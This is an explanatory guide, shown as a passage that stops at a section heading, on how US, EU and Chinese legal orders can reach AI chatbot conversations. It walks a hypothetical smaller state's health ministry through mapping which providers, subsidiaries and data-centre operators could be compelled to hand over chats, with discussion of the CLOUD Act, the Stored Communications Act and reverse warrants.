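# Foreign legal orders for AI chat data, and what smaller states can do about them

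## How an order in one country reaches a chat typed in another

Most people who use an AI chatbot use one run by a foreign company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are American firms, and US courts can order them to hand over what a customer typed, even if the customer lives in Paraguay. Authorities in the European Union and elsewhere claim similar powers over companies that do business with their residents. Here, an AI provider is the company that runs a chatbot service and holds its users' conversations. A legal order is any binding demand that the provider keep or hand over data, such as a warrant, subpoena, production order or court ruling.

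A government whose citizens use AI chat services mainly needs to know what a foreign legal order can obtain, and what a state with neither a large market nor its own AI company can do about it.

### From a phone in Asunción to a server abroad

When someone in Paraguay opens ChatGPT on a phone, attaches a bank statement and asks for help answering a letter from the tax office, the prompt and the file travel to servers that OpenAI uses. The model composes an answer there, and the phone displays it. This user has a consumer account, meaning an ordinary public account rather than one bought by an employer. Under OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy*, whose main text also covers most countries outside Europe, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, of San Francisco is responsible for this user's data.

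OpenAI states on a help page about its consumer services that it stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. It also sends selected portions to outside firms for safety work and for labelling by hand. Authorised staff and contractors may read chats to investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. Apart from the United States, OpenAI's published terms do not name the countries where it and these firms store or handle chats.

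The chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, and it applies the same limit to temporary chats, which never enter the user's history. The limit does not cover content that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and used for training. OpenAI may also keep material from accounts it has banned and anything the law requires it to keep, and it gives a lawful subpoena as an example. So if the user in Asunción deletes the chat on 1 March and a subpoena reaches San Francisco on 10 March, OpenAI may well still have the text, and the order can suspend its deletion.

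Europeans get somewhat different terms. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) makes an Irish subsidiary responsible for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. But the retention periods are the same, and OpenAI still processes the data on servers outside Europe, including in the United States. The policy also applies to British users, though they remain customers of the San Francisco company. Neither policy covers content that OpenAI processes for business customers, whose contracts set the terms.

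### What the provider holds

Laws on access to data usually separate what a person wrote from related records. Chat content means the prompts a user enters, the files they upload and the answers they receive. Account data means everything else the provider knows about the user. At OpenAI that includes the user's name, date of birth, payment details, IP address and device type, and the date and time of each request. Account data can matter as much as content, because an investigator who has an anonymous conversation needs only the login records to identify the user.

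The U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, excludes the contents of communications from its rules on customer records. American investigators can get a name or a login record on a much weaker showing than they generally need for content, as the step on US authorities explains. The distinction is not always clear, because OpenAI's usage records include the types of content a user views or engages with, which can reveal a good deal about what someone was asking.

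A second division runs between stored data and live interception. To intercept is to capture a message as it passes, like a wiretap on a phone line; an order for stored data asks a company for copies that it already has. The US Congress dealt with both in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, but in separate parts. One part restricts interception. Another, the Stored Communications Act, governs when communications and computing services may or must disclose what they hold for customers. (Pervaiz (2026) examines how its 1986 definitions apply to AI services in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*.)

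With chatbots, stored data is the greater risk. A phone call leaves no transcript unless somebody records it, whereas a chatbot account holds both sides of every conversation the user has not deleted. One American email warrant, discussed below, demanded everything "for the period of inception of the account to the present". End-to-end encryption lets messaging services carry text they cannot read, but it does not work for ordinary chatbots because the provider's computers need the readable prompt to answer it.

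### The grounds on which states claim the power

A court can order a company to produce records only if the court's state has some connection to the company, the data or the people involved. Lawyers call this authority jurisdiction.

The oldest basis for such orders is territory, since a state has authority over the people, offices and objects inside its borders. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime with more than 60 parties by 2019, takes this approach. The U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) that Article 18 of the convention requires each party to empower its authorities to order a person in its territory to submit data in that person's possession or control. The person must be in the territory, but the data can be stored anywhere.

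States also claim authority by nationality, over companies incorporated or headquartered in their territory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are incorporated and headquartered in the United States.

The newer and more contested basis for an order is that a company offers services in the country. American courts sometimes accept jurisdiction over a foreign company with no US office, depending on how far it has aimed its business at the US. They consider whether it advertises there, how interactive its website is, and how many people there use it. The EU's e-Evidence rules, which took effect in August 2026, are more direct. They require providers that offer services in the Union to name an establishment or legal representative there, even if their headquarters are overseas, so that authorities always have someone to serve with an order.

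With so many grounds available, several governments can claim the same data. The law firm CMS, in *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, describes a case from Canada. In April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to give the federal police subscriber and account data linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud objected that the Canadian subsidiary had no access to the data and that disclosure would break French law. The court ruled against it in September 2025, and the company applied for judicial review. No American authority was involved, although the debate sometimes treats foreign orders as a uniquely American problem. The US Justice Department lists Brazil, Colombia, Montenegro, Peru and Serbia among the many countries that assert authority over data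 stored abroad.

Paraguay could make its own claim, because the user lives there and OpenAI offers its service there. American and Paraguayan courts may both have a respectable legal argument, but only the American court can hold the company in contempt. US law, as the Justice Department points out, does not require a provider to comply with a foreign order, so the country that issued the order has to enforce it under its own law. A Paraguayan judge can do very little if the provider has no office, staff or assets in Paraguay.

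### Microsoft Ireland and the move from location to control

For a short time it seemed that storing data abroad might protect it from American orders. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for an MSN email account after finding probable cause to believe that someone was using it for drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account data, which it kept in the United States, but refused to hand over the emails, which were in Dublin.

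The data was in Ireland because Microsoft stored accounts near the country a user named when signing up, to cut delays. It did not check whether the answer was true. Staff at some of its American offices could collect the data with a database program, without going to Ireland.

The government argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, so Microsoft, which was in the United States and controlled the emails, had to produce them wherever they were stored. The magistrate judge and then the district court agreed. In *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed them. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication in a law from 1986, years before there was a public, worldwide internet. Congress had also chosen the word "warrant",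 and warrants traditionally apply only within the country. The government conceded that the Act's warrant provisions did not apply abroad, but argued that this warrant was domestic because Microsoft would disclose the emails in the United States. The court disagreed because Microsoft would have to fetch them from Dublin.

The ruling was a careful reading of an old statute, but it had awkward results. A suspect in New York could put emails beyond the reach of a warrant by claiming to live in Ireland. Sometimes the user had no say in where the data was stored. In *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google* (2017), a Pennsylvania case before Judge Sánchez, the FBI wanted data from four accounts belonging to US citizens for two domestic fraud investigations. Google resisted handing over data it had chosen to store overseas, though a magistrate judge had ordered it to comply in full. According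 to the Justice Department, many other American courts also disagreed with the Second Circuit.

Congress settled the matter on 23 March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. It added one sentence to the Stored Communications Act, now section 2713 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. That sentence requires a provider to preserve or disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The phrase covers data a company can obtain as well as data it holds. The government then got a new warrant for the Dublin emails, and in April the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) dismissed the dispute as moot.

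The Justice Department's case for a test based on control is largely practical. Big providers automatically split data into pieces and move it between countries, so investigators, and sometimes the company itself, cannot say where a file is at a given moment. By the time a request reaches one country's government, the data may be in another. This is an advocate's account, and its claim that the Act "simply clarified" existing law is generous, since a federal appeals court had ruled against the department on that point in 2016. CMS writes instead that the Act extended American powers to data overseas. The department is right, though, that the Act did not bring any new company under US jurisdiction. It took away the argument that a company already under that jurisdiction could decline to produce data because the server was in another country.

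Data residency, the storage of data in a chosen country, therefore does less than its sellers may imply. A ministry can buy an AI model through a regional cloud, meaning an American cloud company's data centre in or near its own country. The files then stay close by, which improves speed and helps with compliance with local rules. Whether an American order can reach them depends on who controls them. The law firm CMS takes the view that a local entity with a US parent remains subject to the CLOUD Act. The Justice Department is more guarded, and says that a parent's control over data held by a subsidiary depends on the facts. A careful adviser would plan on the CMS view and keep the department's caveat as a fallback argument. Data localisation laws, which compel storage at home, have the same weakness if the operator of the data centre is foreign.

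### Smaller states, and who in them is affected

Small states are usually defined by population. The Forum of Small States, a group at the United Nations, set its limit at ten million people when it began in 1992. It has 108 members, some of which have since grown past that limit. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) note that Singapore and Rwanda produced an AI playbook for the group in 2024, and conclude from it that small states gain sovereignty more through coalitions than through isolation.

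A "smaller state" here is one that hosts no leading AI provider and whose market alone is too small for providers to adapt to. Population is a poor guide to who can influence a provider. Peru, with more than 30 million people, very probably qualifies as a smaller state. Ireland is harder to classify. It has few people, but the subsidiary responsible for OpenAI's users across most of Europe is based there, and an Irish court can send it an order. OpenAI's privacy terms give a rough idea of which markets providers adapt to. Europeans have their own version and South Koreans have an addendum, while Paraguayans get the general text.

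In a smaller state, users tell chatbots about medical, financial and family matters, officials paste in draft policy, and firms upload contracts and client files. All of them would like to keep foreign courts from obtaining this data.

Police and prosecutors have the opposite complaint, that data held by foreign providers is too hard to get. A prosecutor in Asunción may need the chats of a suspect who lives a few streets away, in a case that may be entirely domestic except that the provider is American. Many US providers will not give certain data directly to a foreign authority for fear of breaking American law. The prosecutor then has to use mutual legal assistance, the treaty procedure by which one government asks another to obtain evidence for it. Successful requests for data took ten months on average, according to a 2017 estimate repeated in the 2020 *American Journal of International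 Law* note *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement*.

The Microsoft ruling also hurt foreign investigators. While it stood, American authorities could not compel providers to produce data stored abroad, even for their own cases, so they could not get it for foreign governments that asked for help. The CLOUD Act restored that power. A ministry that wants to put its citizens' chats beyond the reach of American courts should therefore talk to its own prosecutors first, because their requests have to go through those same courts unless a domestic company holds the data.

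## Finding out which companies can be ordered to hand over the chats

In a hypothetical smaller state outside Europe, health ministry staff use AI in three ways. Nurses in rural clinics draft referral letters with free ChatGPT accounts on their own phones. The head office summarises insurance claims with a model it buys from an American cloud company, which runs it in a data centre in a larger neighbouring country. The national hospital uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and a domestic company runs it on servers in the capital. The minister wants to know which foreign courts could obtain what patients have told the ministry's staff.

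The official who gets this job should begin with companies and leave the foreign statutes for later, because a court needs somebody to address its order to. The work is the same for each arrangement:

1. Find the company that contracts with the user. The terms of use or the signed contract will name it, and it may not be the company whose brand is on the screen.
2. Trace its owners to the top of the group, through company registers or the provider's own list of affiliates.
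3. Add the company that supplies the cloud, the data-centre operator if that is a different company, and every subcontractor that handles chats.
4. Beside each name, note what the company can read or retrieve. It may be whole conversations, a few samples, login records or nothing.
5. Add the countries whose courts can bind the company, because it has its headquarters, offices or servers there or does enough business there.

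A company that can retrieve nothing, such as the landlord of the building, can come off the list.

### The nurses' accounts and OpenAI's two companies

The nurses live outside Europe, so their provider is OpenAI's San Francisco company. Only residents of Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) get the service from OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the user's provider determines where a government has to send its request. American agencies send warrants and subpoenas to the San Francisco company. The ministry's own prosecutors can also write to it, and OpenAI may comply if their order would bind a company in their country and disclosure is consistent with US law. Otherwise they need a treaty or another government channel. For users of the Irish subsidiary, such as someone in Lyon, the policy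 directs every non-Irish authority, including American agencies, to Irish legal process, usually through mutual legal assistance, with a similar exception for some direct requests.

The protection that Europeans have on paper, and that the nurses lack, is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), which names the firms that handle business customers' data, gives OpenAI, LLC as the parent of the Irish company, and OpenAI OpCo as the parent of OpenAI, LLC. OpenAI OpCo, the company that American agencies serve with orders, is therefore two levels above the one in Dublin. Under its Europe privacy policy, OpenAI also discloses personal data to affiliates, including companies that control it. An American judge could skip the Irish company and ask whether the one in San Francisco can obtain the text. OpenAI's request policy sets out how the company wants governments to proceed,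 but it cannot remove a power that US law gives to US courts. When OpenAI moved its European users to the Irish company in February 2024, experts quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* already had doubts about remaining American influence. The move certainly gave Irish courts a company to address, but it is much less clear whether it reduced the power of American courts.

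Business customers are divided between the two companies in nearly the same way. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), customers based in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contract with the Irish company, and all others, including those in Britain, contract with the American one. But the Irish company processes any data that falls under European or Swiss data protection law, whichever company signed the contract. Both companies could therefore handle data for a tour operator in the ministry's country that sells holidays to Germans.

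The list for business products also names 19 outside firms. Six are American companies that supply cloud infrastructure (Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras). Others see much less of the data. TaskUs, in the Philippines, answers support cases that customers choose to share and reviews samples of content that OpenAI's models have flagged. A Philippine court could in principle order TaskUs to hand over those samples, but the firm would have no complete conversation history to give. OpenAI publishes no such list for ordinary consumer chats, so some entries in the nurses' row will have to be "unknown".

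### When a parent must produce what its subsidiary holds

The head office signed its contract with the cloud company's subsidiary in the neighbouring country. Courts there can order the subsidiary to produce the insurance claims because it and the servers are both in their territory. Whether an American court can get them depends on how much control the American parent has.

The German interior ministry commissioned an opinion on the same problem from legal scholars at the University of Cologne. It became public through a freedom-of-information request, as heise online reported in *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. The scholars concluded that American authorities could obtain data even if an American company set up a subsidiary under German law and kept the cloud's hardware in Germany, as long as the American company can get its subsidiary to hand the data over.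 If the parent company refuses to instruct its subsidiary to do so, a court can impose fines or criminal penalties on the parent.

They rely mainly on a 1959 ruling about a bank by the federal appeals court in New York. The judges held that a company controls a branch's records if any officer or agent has the power to have them sent to head office for any corporate purpose. The scholars extend this rule to subsidiaries, which, unlike branches, are separate companies. That is reasonable where the parent owns all the shares and can instruct the directors, but it is still an inference. The US Justice Department takes the more guarded position that control over a subsidiary's data depends on the facts, which allows for exceptions.

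American courts also disagree about what control means. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to the documents, others whether it has the practical ability to get them. The two tests will usually give the same answer for a wholly owned subsidiary, but they can give different answers if a local firm runs the data centre under licence and the American company supplies software and remote support. The American company may then have no right to the customers' files, although its engineers could copy them. An official assessing this kind of "sovereign" cloud should plan for the practical test, because nobody can know in advance which court will hear the case.

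Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues (2026) discuss a useful question in *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures*: who can administer, access and recover the service? The head office can ask its supplier this in writing. If engineers in Seattle can log in to fix a fault, or if the parent company keeps the backups, the American company belongs on the list, marked as having full access.

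A parent company can also be exposed to orders through its subsidiary. The Ontario order to OVHcloud, described earlier, went to a Canadian subsidiary for data on servers in Europe and Australia. The Cologne scholars found it less clear whether US surveillance law also covers the parent or sister company of a provider that has to comply.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

American control of foreign data centres is common, especially of the expensive ones. The best count is in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 the researchers searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, used Google and trade databases where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth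 $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the centre or provided cloud services from it.

| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

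American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, because their projects are larger. Their share of investment was about 75% among projects whose operator the researchers could identify. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of all investment at about 53%, but this includes Chinese companies' data centres inside China. Without those, it is about 49%.

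Investment value stands in for computing capacity because few projects publish how many chips they have. It is a fair rough guide, since bigger and better-equipped centres cost more. But the same sum buys different amounts of computing in different countries, large buyers get discounts, many projects have no published value, and some of those announced may never open. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so they miss everything announced since.

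Even a perfect measure of capacity would not show where people's chats are, because a centre can spend most of its time training models and hold no conversations. The company that runs a building also can't always read the data inside it. Equinix, for example, is on the researchers' starting list of American operators, but it mainly rents out space and power to other companies. The figures are good evidence that a data centre on home soil may well have a foreign operator, but the ministry cannot use them to find out who can read its insurance claims.

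The pattern by country is more useful to a smaller state. In 26 countries, all the investment with a known American or Chinese operator came from American companies, and in eight it all came from Chinese companies. The Chinese presence was mostly in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Only five countries had both American and Chinese investment: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

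### Chatbots hosted in China

Suppose the official finds that some nurses have switched to DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot. Under DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), a company in Hangzhou controls the service and collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China. Théodore Christakis notes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that there is no European company between that company and its users, even those in Europe. The nurses' own government would therefore have to pursue the Hangzhou company.

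China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Richardson and colleagues add that China, like the United States, has laws that compel its companies to meet government demands for data wherever they store it. So the Chinese government can demand data that a Chinese company holds in Ghana as well as data it holds in Hangzhou. DeepSeek's policy allows it to share personal data with public authorities, but Christakis notes that the company has disclosed nothing about possible access by Chinese authorities under national security laws. The official can establish that Chinese authorities have the power to demand the data, but not how often they use it.

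Some links between companies are hard to find in documents. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had deciphered obscured code in DeepSeek's web login page and found connections to computers owned by China Mobile, a state telecoms company barred from operating in the US. The researchers said the code could send some login information to China Mobile. In South Korea, DeepSeek blocked transfers to another company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, after the data protection regulator stepped in.

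Apps that other developers build on DeepSeek's platform are also easy to miss, because DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover them. A locally branded health app may send every question to Hangzhou, and only its developer's own policy would disclose this. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Australia has banned DeepSeek from government devices and that the Czech Republic has banned its services from public administration. A device ban like Australia's would not cover the nurses' own phones.

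### The hospital's local model

The hospital's list has the hospital itself, the domestic company that runs the servers, and any contractor who can log in to maintain them, but not the developer of the model. DeepSeek also publishes its models for download, and if the hospital used one, its prompts would stay on its own servers, as Christakis explains. The step on choosing AI services covers the security flaws of such models.

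Even a domestic operator may be subject to American orders if it has ties to the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *Memorandum* (2024), a law firm's advice on when a European company stays outside the CLOUD Act, sets a strict standard. The company must have no US parent, and any US sister company or subsidiary must have no control over the data. If it has no US sister company or subsidiary, it must do too little business there for American courts to claim jurisdiction. The firm also advises against employing US nationals who have access to the data. This is cautious advice to a client. According to the Cologne opinion, which is less strict on one point, a US subsidiary does not by itself give American courts jurisdiction over its foreign parent for every kind of claim.

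Selling to Americans can be enough to give American courts jurisdiction over a foreign company for some claims. The Cologne scholars describe Scrutinizer, a German software firm that billed in euros and had no American office, staff or distributors. It did have an English-language website and, between 2014 and 2017, 156 American customers. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Boston held that Scrutinizer could be sued in the United States. (The scholars' opinion attributes the ruling to the Supreme Court but cites the appeals court.) This jurisdiction covers only disputes connected with the company's American business, so the hospital's records would probably fall outside it. The official should still ask the operator whether it has American customers, and ask again if its ownership changes.

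### Where the mapping goes wrong

The most common mistake is to infer jurisdiction from a server's internet address, which doesn't show who can retrieve the conversation. OpenAI's business products, for example, use the delivery network Cloudflare, which handles traffic at whichever of its centres is closest to the user. An official who looks up a chatbot's address may therefore find a data centre in the next city and wrongly conclude that the chats are there.

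Residency contracts can lead to the same error. In OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, data residency means that content is stored in a chosen region. Running the model there is a separate option, open only to eligible customers. Without it, a claim stored in one country may be sent to another each time the model reads it. The Cologne scholars consider data stored or processed in the United States subject to Section 702, the US law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, so a server there gives American agencies another way to get the data.

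Maps also go out of date. OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* (2025) had Microsoft processing business data in 16 countries in April 2025, and by July 2026 it was 23. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft added OpenAI as a subcontractor for some of its Copilot assistants, so OpenAI's own infrastructure can handle requests that would normally run on Microsoft's. A ministry's map of Copilot from May would therefore be missing OpenAI. OpenAI's business customers have 30 days from notice of a new subcontractor to object, so someone at the ministry has to receive and read those notices.

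Richardson and colleagues found no named operator for more than half of their projects, and officials will also meet suppliers that do not name one. If a supplier will not name the data-centre operator in writing, the official should leave the entry blank rather than fill in the answer they hope for, and the ministry should treat the arrangement as open to foreign orders until the supplier names the operator.

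## Checking what US authorities can demand

The ministry's official now has a list of companies and what each one can read or retrieve. The official next adds a column for what American authorities could make the American companies hand over.

US law has several kinds of order, and some are much easier to get than others. For each kind, the official should ask who can issue it, what that authority has to show, what data it obtains and whether the user finds out.

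| Order | Who issues it | What the authority must show | What it obtains | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Any federal or state authority | Nothing | A frozen copy, kept by the provider | Not from the authority |
| Subpoena | A grand jury, a trial court or an agency with the power | Usually just relevance | Basic account data | Not from the authority |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal case | Other account data | Not from the authority |
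| Search warrant | A federal or state judge | Probable cause | Chat content and account data | Only if the provider tells them |
| Emergency disclosure | Nobody; the provider decides | A danger of death or serious injury | Whatever relates to the emergency | Only if the provider tells them |
| National Security Letter | The FBI | Relevance to a terrorism or counterintelligence case | Account data | The FBI can forbid the provider to tell them |
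| Section 702 directive | The Attorney General and the intelligence director | A foreigner abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence | Chat content and account data | Almost never |

### Orders in a criminal investigation

Suppose a detective in Ohio suspects that someone is using one of the nurses' accounts to sell prescription painkillers to American buyers. The detective can first ask OpenAI to preserve the account's data, without involving a judge. Under section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider must preserve what it holds on an account for 90 days if an American authority requests it, and for another 90 if the authority asks again. The detective gets no data at this stage, but if the nurse deletes the chat the next morning, OpenAI has to keep its copy.

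With a subpoena, the detective can then get the user's name and address, session times and lengths, IP address, types of service used and any payment details. For other account data, such as detailed usage logs, a judge must find "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.

The detective normally needs a warrant to read the chats, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in the account. The authorities do not have to notify the nurse, but OpenAI can unless a court forbids it. The nurse cannot sue OpenAI in an American court for complying with a valid order.

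The text of the 1986 law protects chats less than providers' practice of requiring warrants suggests. It requires a warrant only for content that a communications service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for content held by a computing service, an authority may instead use a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer, and it can sometimes delay the notice. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and large providers have generally insisted on one since. OpenAI's policy is to disclose user content only "in response to a valid warrant or equivalent", as quoted in Riana Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. The policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is vaguer and mentions subpoenas and court orders as well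 as warrants.

*Warshak* rests on the Constitution, so it is unclear how far a foreigner abroad could rely on it. The warrant requirement for a nurse's year-old chat may therefore depend partly on OpenAI's own policy, which the company could change.

### Emergencies and letters from the FBI

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to disclose customers' content voluntarily, except in emergencies. A provider may hand over chats without an order, but doesn't have to, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the matter cannot wait. OpenAI's staff review some chats for abuse, so the company could be the first to notice a threat.

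A National Security Letter is a demand that the FBI issues without a judge. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the FBI can use these letters to obtain phone and internet account records, financial records and credit reports relevant to a pending national security investigation. It cannot use them to obtain what a user typed. The FBI issued between about 8,900 and 11,200 letters each year from 2023 to 2025, counting all kinds of company and both Americans and foreigners.

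Account data alone can be sensitive for a ministry. A list of login times and internet addresses could show which officials were working late on a trade negotiation, and from which city.

### What the CLOUD Act clause covers

The CLOUD Act applies the orders listed above to data stored abroad and did not add a new one. Section 2713 of the U.S. Code requires a provider to "comply with the obligations of this chapter", the Stored Communications Act, for data in its possession, custody or control, whether that data "is located within or outside of the United States". The detective in Ohio therefore needs the same warrant for a chat stored in Dublin as for one stored in Texas.

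The clause also doesn't mention the user's nationality or place of residence, so a foreign user's chats are as open to a warrant as those of someone in Ohio. Providers can sometimes ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, as the step on objecting to orders explains.

The clause binds only "a provider of electronic communication service or remote computing service", terms that Congress defined in 1986.

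### Whether a chatbot fits a law from 1986

An electronic communication service lets people send or receive messages, as email does. A remote computing service gives the public storage or processing on someone else's computers. In 1986, a firm might have used one by sending its records to an outside company with a bigger computer. A chatbot does some of what each kind of service does.

Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in surveillance law, argue that an AI company is at least a remote computing service. According to Pfefferkorn's summary, they use the law's legislative history to show that a prompt can be the contents of a communication "even if there is no second party or communicant". This counters the objection that a chatbot conversation involves only one person.

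Pfefferkorn adds that American courts have dealt with the same situation on ordinary websites for more than 20 years. A browser and a server exchange information with no human recipient, and judges have readily treated this as an electronic communication. They have sometimes disagreed over what counts as content, but search queries and text typed into web forms have qualified. A prompt is very similar to a search query, and Pfefferkorn thinks the chatbot's answer is content too.

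Prosecutors seem to agree. In 2025 an agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a federal police agency, cited the Stored Communications Act when applying for the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Pfefferkorn doesn't put much weight on this, because the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form for email. The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but the papers are sealed, so the public cannot see which law it cited.

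*Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026), by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that lawyers on a 2026 conference panel also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots, but accepted that its technical, outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. For example, the rule on remote computing covers only content that the provider keeps "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and has no authority to access for other services. OpenAI may use consumers' chats to improve its models unless they opt out, so a lawyer could argue that the rule does not cover the nurses' chats. It would be more likely to cover the head office's insurance claims if the contract bars the supplier from using them for anything beyond providing its service.

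The warrant rule for the communications route covers messages in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as temporary storage during transmission or a copy kept as a backup. Courts disagree about whether an email still qualifies after its recipient has read it. A saved chat history is at least as hard to fit into this definition.

### What foreigners would lose if the Act did not apply

A court ruling that the Act doesn't cover AI providers would probably be of little help to officials abroad, even though section 2713 would then not apply to those providers. American courts could make companies produce foreign records long before the CLOUD Act, as the 1959 bank ruling shows. If the Act did not apply, a prosecutor could try to get a nurse's chats with an ordinary grand jury subpoena, as if they were a bank's paperwork, without getting a warrant or notifying the nurse. OpenAI could still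 insist on a warrant, but it would have to rely on constitutional arguments, which are weaker for a foreigner.

The ban on voluntarily disclosing content would also end, so an AI company could give chats to any government that asked, subject to its privacy terms and other laws. The ministry's own prosecutors might welcome that, but prosecutors in every neighbouring country would too.

The distinction would matter less to intelligence agencies. Shanzay Pervaiz, whose study the first step mentioned, points out that the Act's definitions also shape Section 702. But Congress gave Section 702 a longer list of providers, and in 2024 extended it to any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. It made a few exemptions, including for restaurants and homes. An American company that only rents out the server hall could fall under this wording, so if the ministry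 is worried about intelligence collection, the official should add such landlords back to the map.

The first National Security Letter rule would probably be narrower, because the provision for internet records applies to communications companies.

### Searches that start from a prompt

Most orders name an account, but in a reverse search, authorities start with something a person did and ask a company who did it. Police have used geofence warrants to ask Google which phones were near a crime scene, and keyword warrants to ask who searched for a particular address.

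The ChatGPT warrant from 2025 worked similarly. The Congressional Research Service describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Agents investigating child exploitation knew their suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about unrelated exchanges with ChatGPT, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant application identified the account by that prompt, entered on about 18 April 2025, and by ChatGPT's answers. The court ordered OpenAI to provide the user's name, login details, session history and internet addresses for that month.

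This search was narrow because the agents wanted one person and had an odd question, an approximate date and the text of the replies. But a company that can find the one account that sent a particular prompt can probably find every account that sent a more ordinary prompt. Pfefferkorn notes that doing so would breach OpenAI's rule that a demand must "unambiguously identify" the accounts. Google's experience suggests that such demands could become common. After it began to comply with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google later changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them.

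These searches can expose a smaller state's citizens because they select people by what they typed, regardless of nationality. If police in Arizona requested a list of everyone who had recently asked ChatGPT how much fentanyl is dangerous, it could include nurses in the ministry's clinics who had asked as part of their jobs. Nothing in the law requires anyone to tell the nurses.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that the Act probably does not authorise reverse searches and that they likely violate the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. The Supreme Court addressed part of this question in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police got a geofence warrant for phones near the scene, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*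 (2026). Google's location records led them to Okello Chatrie.

Earlier rulings on the third-party doctrine both helped and hurt the prosecution. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that people lose their constitutional privacy in records they voluntarily give to a bank, but in 2018 it refused to apply that rule to 127 days of phone location records. In *Chatrie* it went further, ruling six to three that police conducted a search even though they wanted only two hours of data and Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

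Police therefore need a valid warrant for such records. The majority left the lower courts to decide whether a geofence warrant can be valid, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026). That question matters most for prompt-based searches, because a warrant must specify what police may look for.

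*Chatrie* was about location data, so it does not settle whether chats have the same protection, but it supports the argument that they do. People type prompts deliberately, which makes chats more like the bank records in the 1976 case. But Chatrie had also chosen to turn on his location history, and the Court protected him anyway. Chats can also reveal more about someone than a map of their movements. But the conference panel warned that a user who connects a chatbot to several outside tools may have a weaker claim, because more companies can see the data.

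### Why a foreigner abroad has a weaker claim

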